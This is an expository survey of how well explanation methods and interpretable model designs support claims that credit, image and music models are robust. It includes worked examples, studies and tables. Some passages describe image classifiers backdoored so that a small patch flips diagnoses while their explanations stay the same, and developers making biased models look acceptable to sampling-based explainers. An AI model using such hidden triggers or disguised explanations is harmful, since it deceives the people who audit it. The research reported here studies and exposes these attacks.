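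The samples may miss the fault. One uniform sample has a 0.999 probability of missing it, so the probability that 1,000 samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 samples the probability falls below 1%, but faults that depend on several features are much harder to find. If the score drops only when each of five features lies in a particular tenth of its range, the fault covers one input in 100,000. A thousand samples then miss it 99% of the time, and about 460,000 are needed for a 99% chance of finding it.

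Even when a sample hits the fault, the explanation hardly changes, because fitting the surrogate averages out the one result that settles whether the model is robust. When LIME's method fits a straight line to 1,000 evenly spread points, one point that is off by 0.5 changes the line's rise over the whole range by at most 0.003. A validator who looked through the 1,000 outputs would notice the refusal at once.

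Fitting the surrogate to a smaller region reduces the error but doesn't bound it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, the part of the input space it has to describe. A surrogate of the same complexity can follow the model more closely when it has less to cover. But to support a robustness claim, the surrogate has to cover the entire perturbation set, so its coverage can't be reduced any further. Wei and colleagues suggest fitting the surrogate to minimise a high quantile of the error instead of the average. This would at least penalise large gaps, though a 99% quantile still leaves out the worst 1% of inputs.

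### Guarantees for most inputs

Two methods from 2024 attach a guarantee to the surrogate's fidelity, but both guarantees are probabilistic.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) deals with decision trees that imitate an entire model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a tree trained on enough random examples disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of the inputs from the same distribution. For ε = 1%, a bank can say that the tree gives the model's decision for about 99% of its applicants. It can't say this about altered versions of one applicant's record, because those may be so rare in the population that the tree could disagree with the model on all of them and still meet the guarantee.

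Dhurandhar and colleagues look for a "trust region", the largest box around one input in which a given explanation stays close to the model. Their program draws random points in a box and compares the explanation with the model at each. If every point passes, it tries a larger box. If one fails, it tries a box halfway between that one and the last that passed. One version samples more heavily around the points where the explanation and the model agree least.

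The calculation is the same as in the narrow-fault example. If agreement is close to its worst in a fraction p of the box, Q uniform samples will include such a point with probability at least 1 − e^(−pQ). For p = 0.1% and Q = 1,000, this lower bound is 63%. In practice p is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled points. That estimate can also miss a narrow fault that no sample has hit.

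They tested three ways of sampling on an artificial function with ten inputs, for which the correct box extends 0.1 in each direction. With up to 10,000 samples per box, two methods returned 0.1 on average. The third returned 0.117, so it certified boxes that were too large. In most of their experiments, the surrogate passed if its score was within 0.25 of the model's. That limit is five times the applicant's margin, and a stricter one would shrink the region.

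Dhurandhar and colleagues also point out that certifying robustness is a special case of their problem, in which the explanation is a constant. A validator checking robustness can therefore leave out the surrogate and sample the model's own scores. This gives the same kind of guarantee and removes one source of error.

### Unstable explanations

Researchers have also tested whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) trained random forests on standard datasets and explained their predictions with LIME and SHAP. For each test input, they searched nearby inputs for the one whose explanation differed most in proportion to its distance. Some pairs of nearly identical inputs had considerably different explanations. They limited the search to 40 runs of LIME or SHAP per input, so it may have missed worse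 cases.

On an artificial dataset with two features, both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network the explanations varied a lot between neighbouring inputs and often contradicted each other.

In other tests, the model's output barely changed but the explanation changed a lot. Random noise on a handwritten digit had little effect on a network's predicted probability but changed LIME's explanation dramatically. An alteration to a photograph of a dog that people could hardly see lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map, an explanation that marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, looked very different afterwards. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) with a similar finding, that small perturbations of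 the input can change explanations drastically.

Altering the dog photograph changed the explanation but not the classification, so an unstable explanation is poor evidence of a fragile decision. However, when explanations are unstable, one applicant's explanation can't be reused for a slightly different application, and a robustness claim based on that explanation would require such reuse.

Part of the instability comes from the explanation method. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design because it generates a new random neighbourhood every time it runs, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. SHAP's approximations are sensitive to correlated features, the choice of samples and shifts in the data. Random variation between runs may also have inflated Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's figures for LIME, because they divide each difference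 between explanations by the often tiny distance between the inputs.

The rest comes from the model, and theorems limit how large it can be. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's score changes by at most L per unit of straight-line distance, its exact SHAP values change by at most 2√d·L per unit, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the limit is about nine times L. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of LIME that draws its samples from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model's gradient never exceeds M, the expected explanation changes by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance. Tree ensembles don't meet this condition because their scores change in jumps.

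These theorems qualify the claim in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that instability is a structural result of approximation, because they prove that at least some approximate explanations are stable when the model is smooth and there are enough samples. But a validator needs to infer from a stable explanation that the model is smooth, and the theorems don't support that inference. Agarwal and colleagues prove that their expected explanation equals the model's average gradient over the cloud. A fault much narrower than σ nearly disappears in that average, so the explanation can be very stable right next to an input where the decision flips.

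Stability and accuracy can also conflict. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the correct explanation is known. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but the most accurate on two measures. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) cites earlier work that found some explainers too stable to be accurate locally. In the extreme case, a program that returned the same explanation for everyone would be perfectly stable, even where that explanation was wrong.

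### Disagreement and an impossibility theorem

LIME and SHAP can attribute the same decision to different features. Dhurandhar and colleagues found such a case with a boosted-tree model on HELOC, a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. LIME identified the average age of the person's accounts and the number of satisfactory accounts as important, while SHAP ranked an external risk estimate first. SHAP's explanation fitted this person more closely but became inaccurate sooner when applied to similar people. LIME's explanation covered a wider region but fitted it less closely. In another case, the prediction from LIME's surrogate differed from the model's by more than 0.25 even for the person whose decision it was supposed to explain.

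Two explanations of the same prediction can disagree without either being wrong. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) distinguish additive explanations, which divide the prediction among the features, from selective ones, which pick a few features sufficient for it. They find that the two can differ fundamentally for the same input. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant has both. An additive explanation gives each half the credit, while a selective one names either one alone. Both describe the rule correctly, but neither shows that an error in only one of the two entries can't change the decision, which is the most important fact for robustness.

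Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. It is linear if the contributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the contributions for each model. For any sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near the input, including whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases.

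When features are independent and the score is a sum of one-feature functions, an applicant's SHAP value for income is the income function at her income minus its average over the population. Suppose two such models differ only in their income functions, and both give an applicant who earns 41,000 a SHAP value of 0.03 for income. In the first, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it dips sharply between 39,000 and 40,000, but slightly higher scores at other incomes keep the average the same as in the first. Her SHAP reports are identical, but in the second model an error of 2,000 in her income can lead to a refusal.

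The theorem requires a rich class of models. With a linear model, a validator can recover the weight of income by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the person's income and the average, unless the two are equal. The theorem shows that the SHAP report alone can't rule out the dip, but it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually use. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods.

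The problems in these examples are accidental, but *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* also cites a demonstration that developers can deliberately make a biased model look acceptable in sampling-based explanations. A report that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a party with an interest in the result than when it comes from the validator's own testing.

### Explanations trained to withstand changes

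Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to improve the surrogate because a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong feature. If two features always have the same value in the data, a surrogate that relies on one can match, on every record, a model that relies on the other. Once the features take different values, the surrogate and the model give different answers.

Their method, ROPE, trains the surrogate on the worst case instead of the original record. For each record, it finds a small shift of the features that makes the surrogate and the model disagree most, then adjusts the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. In symbols, it minimises the average over x of max over δ of ℓ(f̂(x + δ), f(x + δ)), where δ is the shift and ℓ the error.

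The researchers tested ROPE on three datasets, each with people from two places, such as two states or two counties. They used each method to explain a five-layer neural network with data from one place, then measured fidelity in both. MUSE, an earlier method, describes a whole model with rules.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | MUSE | ROPE with several rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending on bail | 79% → 64% | 76% → 66% | 75% → 59% | 82% → 77% |
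| Finishing school on time | 68% → 57% | 67% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 73% → 71% |
| Diabetes | 81% → 69% | 83% → 68% | 79% → 61% | 84% → 78% |

ROPE lost at most 7% of its fidelity in the new place, compared with 12% to 23% for the other methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, which explain single predictions. To describe the whole network with them, the researchers chose a few representative people and applied each one's explanation to similar people.

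ROPE's objective is much closer than LIME's to what is needed for a robustness claim, because it includes the worst gap for each record. If the average of these worst gaps were at most 0.01, no more than one applicant in five could have a worst gap above 0.05. But ROPE only approximates the worst shift, with a linear estimate or a few samples, so it can't certify that average. On the bail data from the second state, even the best ROPE surrogate disagreed with the network on 23% of people.

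### Changing the model so that its explanation can be checked

A common way to check an explanation of an image classifier is to cover the supposedly unimportant pixels and see whether the output stays the same. If it changes, either the explanation was wrong or the covered image was too unlike the images the network was trained on. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) addressed this ambiguity by changing the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, concludes that attributions from standard models can't be verified.

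DiET starts with a copy of the network and marks every pixel as important. It gradually removes pixels from each image's mask, as long as the output stays nearly the same. Between removals, it retrains the copy to give the same output for the masked image as for the full one, while staying close to the original network. The result is a slightly different network and, for each image, a small set of pixels that should be enough for that network to produce its output.

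On three image datasets, the new network classified at least 99.5% of images the same way as the original. To check the explanations, Bhalla and colleagues added a barely visible patch of noise to all the chest X-rays of healthy people. The original network relied on the patch completely, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patch to the X-rays of people with pneumonia. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the pixels in each explanation and those in the patch was 0.82 for DiET, 0.53 for the next best method, and less than 0.05 for the other three.

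The word "verifiable" has a weaker meaning here than in work on verifiers. Covering the pixels with one colour, or a range of uniform colours, tests only those replacements. Bhalla and colleagues also distinguish robustness to erasing irrelevant features from the usual kind, which concerns small changes to every feature. The explanation applies to the new network, so to rely on it, the owner would have to deploy that network, as with randomised smoothing, or accept that the original may behave differently in the remaining cases.

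### Choosing what to test

An explanation can still be useful for finding counterexamples, because a counterexample is valid no matter what suggested it. In the SHAP report on the applicant with a score of 0.90, card use has the largest contribution. A validator might therefore run the ensemble at every whole percentage of card use from 25% to 31%, each with nine incomes from 39,000 to 43,000. If any of these 63 runs ends in a refusal, the approval isn't robust.

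The chest X-rays show how much the choice of method can matter. If an explanation marks the noise patch, the validator can go straight to the decisive test, which is to move the patch to the other group. The area marked by GradCAM, a popular method for image networks, did not overlap the patch at all, so a validator relying on it would have looked elsewhere. Inputs where an explanation fits the model badly are also worth testing. The search by Dhurandhar and colleagues returns the input with the largest gap it found between the explanation and the model, and a sudden gap may mean that the model's behaviour changes there.

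Using explanations to decide which tests to leave out is riskier, since a score can be sensitive to a feature even when its SHAP value is zero. A misleading explanation wastes some computing time if it is only used to add tests to a fixed list, but it can hide a fault if it is used to remove them. Camburu and colleagues warn of a related circularity, in which researchers commonly validate explainers on real networks by assuming that the networks behave reasonably. A validator can't assume this about the model under review.

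### Deploying the surrogate

The gap between a surrogate and the model it imitates matters only while the model makes the decisions. If a lender trains a small tree to imitate its network and then replaces the network with the tree, anything proved about the tree applies to the lender's decisions.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama took this approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and the resulting rule is called a policy. Their method, VIPER, turns a neural network policy into a decision tree. A tree trained only on the network's own games would make small mistakes and end up in situations the network never reached. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each situation, adds these examples to the training data and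 trains a new tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose more reward.

They verified a different property in each of three tasks. In a version of the video game Pong where the policy receives positions and speeds instead of an image, they proved that the tree's choice of action was robust to small changes in the input. They also proved that the tree never loses a simplified Pong, and that it keeps the system stable in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. Replacing the original network with the tree caused no measurable loss of performance in any of the three tasks.

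These are small control problems with only a few inputs, and the same success isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The proofs for the simplified game and the pole also depend on equations for how the ball and the cart move, so they hold only to the extent that those equations are accurate. A lender has no such equations for its borrowers, but it doesn't need them to prove local robustness or monotonicity, because those properties depend only on the tree.

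The lender would have to accept different decisions for one in twenty applicants if the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. Fidelity doesn't measure whether those changes are for the worse, because it is calculated against the network's outputs, including its mistakes. To find out, the lender has to compare both models' predictions with borrowers' repayment records. The comparison should also include a tree trained directly on those records, since imitating the network may bring no advantage.

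## Deep networks designed to be interpretable

Scorecards and small trees work poorly on images, sound and text because a threshold on one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, doesn't mean anything by itself, unlike a threshold on income. For such data, researchers have designed deep networks that turn the input into parts or concepts, then make the decision from those in a way people can follow. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe a common belief that these networks are also more robust to accidental errors and deliberate manipulation. Tests of this belief have had mixed results.

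### A readable last step

Baniecki and Biecek write a deep network designed to be interpretable as h(g(f(x))). The encoder f is an ordinary deep network that turns the input x into a long list of numbers with no individual meaning. The layer g turns these into scores for parts or concepts, and h, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a decision.

A prototype network scores how closely some part of an image resembles each of its stored examples, or prototypes, such as the wing of a bird in the training data. One such network, PIP-Net, allows no negative weights in its last step, so that step works like a scorecard, adding points for each prototype found.

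In a concept bottleneck model, the scores stand for concepts that people have named, such as "red wing". The original version needs training data labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. A user who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see whether the decision changes.

A self-explaining network lets the weight of each concept vary with the input. Its output is usually a sum θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + …, where cᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i in input x and θᵢ(x) is its weight. Neural additive models don't need an encoder to extract concepts, because each of their networks takes a single named feature.

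### What a proof about the last step covers

Suppose a concept bottleneck model labels a photograph "cardinal" if 3 × red + 2 × crest − 2 × long bill is at least 3. For one photograph the concept scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 4.1. As with any scorecard, one line of arithmetic proves that the label is robust to errors of up to 0.1 in each concept score, since the total is still 3.4 in the worst case.

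However, the errors that matter are changes to pixels. If a barely visible change lowers the score for "red" from 0.9 to 0.3, the total falls to 2.3 and the label changes. The proof about the last step is still correct, but it applies only if no concept score moves by more than 0.1, and that depends only on the encoder.

A verifier would have to bound the concept scores over all allowed images, which means verifying the encoder. The encoder usually contains nearly all the weights, so this is about as hard as verifying a black-box network of the same size. Bounding each concept separately can also overestimate the worst case, just as adding up the worst leaves of separate trees can. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) notes that concept bottleneck models typically rely on neural networks and can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial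 attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors.

### Stable weights and unstable concepts

The designers of self-explaining networks tried to build in stability. They required that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖

for inputs x close to x₀. This limits how fast the weights change as the concepts change, but it doesn't limit how fast the concepts change as the pixels do. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, used this gap to attack two networks that classify handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

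The first network, a design that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, used 12 concepts. The attack was designed to alter an image so that the network still predicted the same digit but gave the image the concept scores of a different one. For example, an altered 9 got concept scores close to those of a 2, although the network still classified it as a 9. Measured by concept scores, altered images across the test set were typically closer to an image of another digit than unaltered images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

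The second network, PrototypeDL, compares the whole image with 15 prototypes. Its weights are constant, so the left side of the inequality is always zero and the network meets the stability requirement perfectly. Before the attack, nearly all test images were closer to the prototypes of the right digit than to those of any other. Afterwards, the distances to right and wrong prototypes had almost the same distribution. In one case the network correctly labelled a 2 even though the nearest prototype was a 0.

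These attacks show that an explanation can mislead people even when the model uses it to make the decision. The network computes its answer from the distances, so Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may not match the model doesn't apply. But a small distance to the prototype of a 0 no longer means that the image looks like a 0 to a person. As with the altered photograph of a dog, the attacks don't show that the decisions were fragile.

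### Recognising birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek made this mismatch much larger in ProtoViT, a prototype network for recognising bird species. They replaced its stored prototypes with the most similar pieces of car photographs and then retrained it briefly. The table shows its accuracy on birds with three encoders.

| Encoder | Parameters | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
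| DeiT-Tiny | 5 million | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 12 million | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 22 million | 86.1% | 83.6% |

One altered network recognised a species of auklet mainly because it rated the bird's eye as similar to a car headlight, scoring the match 3.23 out of 4. A person could still read the network's last step as easily as before, and the arithmetic was still correct. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean.

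A second attack changed the decisions themselves. Baniecki and Biecek retrained PIP-Net models for diagnosing skin lesions so that a small patch in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis. Across three encoders, the patch changed between 82% and 91% of predictions, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points. They also trained the networks to give nearly the same explanation with and without the patch, so a doctor who checked the highlighted areas might not notice the attack.

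Both attacks require control over training, so they matter mainly when a model comes from a party the user doesn't fully trust. Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models are harder to manipulate in these ways, because labels fix the meaning of each concept during training and a user can compare a named concept with the image. PIP-Net had problems even without an attacker. It is supposed to abstain on images unlike its training data, but the networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

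For text, Baniecki and Biecek cite Sourati and colleagues (2024), who attacked prototype networks with altered wording and made them more robust by including such alterations in training.

### Emotions in film music

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) reports one of the clearest results in favour of interpretable designs. It compares networks that predict how experts rate film music on eight scales, such as tension, sadness and energy. The data were 360 excerpts from 110 soundtracks, with a tenth held back for testing.

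The interpretable network first predicts seven musical qualities, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then computes the emotions as weighted sums of these. A black-box network predicts the emotions directly. A second black-box network has the same seven-unit bottleneck as the interpretable one, but its training doesn't tie the units to musical qualities, so it can be used to test whether the bottleneck alone affects robustness. Hoedt and colleagues also trained versions of both black-box networks on attacked inputs, a standard defence called adversarial training.

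Every network was trained ten times from different random starting points. The attack then changed each test input slightly, in up to 1,000 steps, to make the predictions as wrong as possible.

| Network | Correlation with expert ratings before the attack |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 |
| Black box with bottleneck | 0.70 |
| Interpretable | 0.67 |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Black box with bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

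The attack increased the prediction error of the two ordinary black-box networks the most. The interpretable network's error rose much less, almost as little as that of the adversarially trained networks, and its training didn't require the extra computation of generating attacks. Its correlation before the attack was also about the same as theirs, so both ways of gaining robustness reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

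The differences from the black-box networks were statistically significant, with t values of 13.0 and 12.1. The test had 359 degrees of freedom, so it probably counted each of the 36 test excerpts ten times, once per training run. Those 360 observations are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the t values imply.

A larger problem is that the interpretable network also learned from 5,000 music snippets that musicians had rated for the seven qualities, while the other networks learned from fewer than 300 excerpts. The additional data could have made the encoder more robust whether or not the qualities meant anything to people. Training a network on some other task with the same snippets would have distinguished the effect of the extra data from the effect of using meaningful qualities. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one interpretable model on one task. The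 study also used an attack rather than a verifier, so stronger attacks might still find larger errors.

### Why studies of concept models disagree

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile two earlier results on images. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) had found that concept bottlenecks made final predictions more accurate under weak and moderate attacks, but Sinha and colleagues (2023) had found that the concept scores were easy to disturb.

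Zhang and colleagues used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers and a set of concept switches into a picture. They could change a picture gradually by changing the random numbers slightly, or switch some of its concepts on or off. They compared a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same pretrained encoder, using only pictures for which both models gave the same prediction before any changes.

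On 200 bird species, the concept model changed its prediction more often than the standard classifier at every strength of both kinds of change, but only the difference with five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On ten easily distinguished classes of objects and animals, neither model's predictions changed much. Randomised smoothing generally certified the standard classifier against larger gradual changes on birds. But the concept model was more robust than the standard classifier when an attack searched for the worst gradual change, and less robust when it searched for the worst change to the concepts.

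The choice of concepts also mattered. On the ten-class task with 27 concepts, the largest number of concept flips changed 9.29% of the concept model's predictions and 9.42% of the standard model's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%, so the order reversed. The differences between the two models are small and give little reason to prefer either design.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves sensitivity instead of removing it, and that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different kinds of robustness. Their certificates cover changes within the generator, which are not the same as all small changes to pixels. They also added the bottleneck to a trained encoder and kept the encoder fixed. In the Linz study, learning the musical qualities changed the encoder, which may help explain why the interpretable network did so much better there.

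### A network that people can read from the first layer

If the encoder is the weak point, one could make it readable too. In *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, Satkiewicz (2024) built a four-layer network with about 5,000 parameters to tell handwritten threes from fives. The first layer pushes each pixel's brightness towards "off", "undecided" or "on". The second checks whether the pixel lies on a bright line. The third compares the image with eight learned shapes, each in 32 slightly different positions. The last checks that a shape typical of one digit is present and that shapes typical of the other are absent.

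The network classified 99.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Without adversarial training, it still classified about 92% correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of automatic attacks, which could change every pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. A version that classifies all ten digits, with about 20,000 parameters, reached 98% on ordinary images and about 80% under attack.

Satkiewicz then removed parts of the network to find out which ones mattered. The shape layer is the main reason people can understand the network, but its readable shapes gave no protection on their own, since attacks easily fooled the layer when it received the raw image. The first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%, and the second added about six points. Random noise in the training images accounted for about 62 points.

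They did help Satkiewicz see what was wrong. The mismatched shapes showed that large changes in brightness were adding up, which led to the design of the first two layers. Varshney and Alemzadeh had this kind of benefit in mind, where a person reads a model and corrects a fault. But handwritten digits are almost black and white, so rounding the brightness removes little useful information. Satkiewicz acknowledges that the approach may be difficult to extend to harder images. The 92% accuracy was also measured under attack and is not certified.

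### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, and each unit tends to take part in many unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models.

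The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same general performance. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

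Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text so far and compares the average with a threshold. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability that nobody could interpret in this way.

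Gao and colleagues did not prove that no other counterexamples exist. To check a circuit, they froze the rest of the network at average values and measured whether the circuit could still do its task on examples of that task. On other inputs, the rest of the network may interfere. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to other parts of the network, and they say that their way of freezing those parts is an imperfect test.

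Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can also understand single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule reliably worked on new text. About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights met this standard in a sparse model by Gao and colleagues and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

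### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A detailed account of a network's internal workings can help a verifier, unlike LIME and SHAP reports. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for a very small transformer whose task is to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer, 8,320 weights by the dimensions they report, and a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input.

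After training, Gross and colleagues worked out how the network finds the largest number. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output. They used this account to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 50, 12, 7, 31, it checks sequences that combine 50 and 31 with copies of 12, and sequences that combine them with copies of 7. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, roughly because an average of the effects of 12 and 7 can't be worse than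 the worse of the two alone.

Even shorter proofs use the explanation of attention in more detail. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and always assume the worst member of that group. The table gives averages over 151 networks that differed only in their random starting points.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
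| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Numbers grouped by size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one of the tightening steps | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is weaker by less than five percentage points. The third saves relatively little more computation and weakens the bound by another 25 points, although the networks themselves are no less accurate. A mistaken account of the network can weaken the bound but can't make these proofs false, because they use the worst case for whatever the account leaves out.

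This worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to scaling. The small unexplained parts of the network rarely all push towards a wrong answer, but a proof has to allow for that possibility unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. Interval bounds become loose for a similar reason.

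A computer can run this network on every possible input, so the short proofs aren't needed in practice. They would be useful for longer inputs, since ten numbers instead of four already allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations. The theorem also concerns average accuracy rather than local robustness, so a bound of 95.3% doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular input.

Later work applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) took competing explanations of networks that combine permutations, converted them into proofs, and compared them by how short the proofs were and how much accuracy they guaranteed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to a layer of ReLU units, which the transformer in the original work didn't have. Researchers now use such proofs largely to judge explanations, and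 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them mainly for that purpose.

### Large language models

None of these works proves that a large language model is robust. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully with their method or to train an interpretable one from scratch. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability and are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Researchers have so far written the compact proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing them as the key bottleneck for larger models.

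Gao and colleagues suggest two more modest goals. One is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The other is to build a sparse model that imitates a large dense one only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal. In a first experiment, they linked a sparse model to a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, and experiments on small models can't rule this out.

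## Accuracy and measured robustness of transparent models

A model that is easy to verify may not be robust, and even if it is, it may not be accurate. A lender could verify a model quickly and find that an error of one percentage point could change the decision for hundreds of applicants. A readable model's robustness depends mostly on where its thresholds lie. Moving them may reduce accuracy, as may requiring the model to be readable.

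### Thresholds near many applicants

Suppose a tree splits 1,000 applicants at a card use of 30% and gives the two sides different decisions. If 150 of them are within 3 percentage points of 30%, an error of 3 points in measured card use could change the decision for any of those 150. If only 40 are within 3 points of 36%, moving the threshold there would reduce the number of decisions at risk to 40.

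An ordinary training algorithm ignores this difference. If the split at 30% misclassifies 200 applicants and the split at 36% misclassifies 210, it picks 30%. A robust training algorithm also counts the applicants whom the split classifies correctly but could misclassify after an error. If there are 90 of these at 30% and 25 at 36%, the totals are 290 and 235, so it picks 36%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how close the thresholds in ordinary trees lie to real records. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, took 100 correctly classified test records per dataset, and found the smallest change that flipped each decision, allowing all features to change at once. The average was 0.08 on a diabetes dataset. On a dataset of spam emails it was 0.00 after rounding, so almost any error could flip a typical decision. Verifying these trees takes one pass through the leaves, and the results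 mostly show poor robustness.

### When small and robust models exist

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked what properties data must have for a tree to be accurate, robust and small. A natural candidate is what they call r-separation, which means that any two records with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature, so the boxes of radius r around them don't overlap.

Separation guarantees that an accurate and robust tree exists, but that tree may be large. If all features lie between −1 and 1, a tree of depth at most 6d/r can classify every training record correctly, where d is the number of features. The proof divides each feature's range into bins about r wide. With 8 features and r = 0.5, the permitted depth is 96, and a tree that deep can have too many leaves to store.

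Some well-separated data require a very large tree, however the tree is built. Suppose each record consists of d yes-or-no features and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. These data are as well separated as possible, since any two distinct records have opposite values in at least one feature. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree with an accuracy of 0.5 + γ still needs at least γ·2ᵈ nodes. With 20 features, even 60% accuracy requires at least about 105,000 nodes.

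A stronger condition, linear separability with a margin, guarantees a small model. It requires some weighted average of the features to be at least γ for every positive record and at most −γ for every negative one. The weights can all be nonnegative, because one can reverse any feature that counts against a positive label. For any weighting of the records, some rule of the form "feature i is at least θ" then beats guessing by nearly γ/2. With γ = 0.1, that rule classifies about 55% of the records correctly, by weight.

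A boosting algorithm can combine such rules by repeatedly reweighting the records and adding the best rule for the new weights. The finished model predicts "positive" if at least half of the rules hold, so it is a risk score, a scorecard with one point per rule. The number of rules needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to (1/γ²) log(1/ε), regardless of the number of features.

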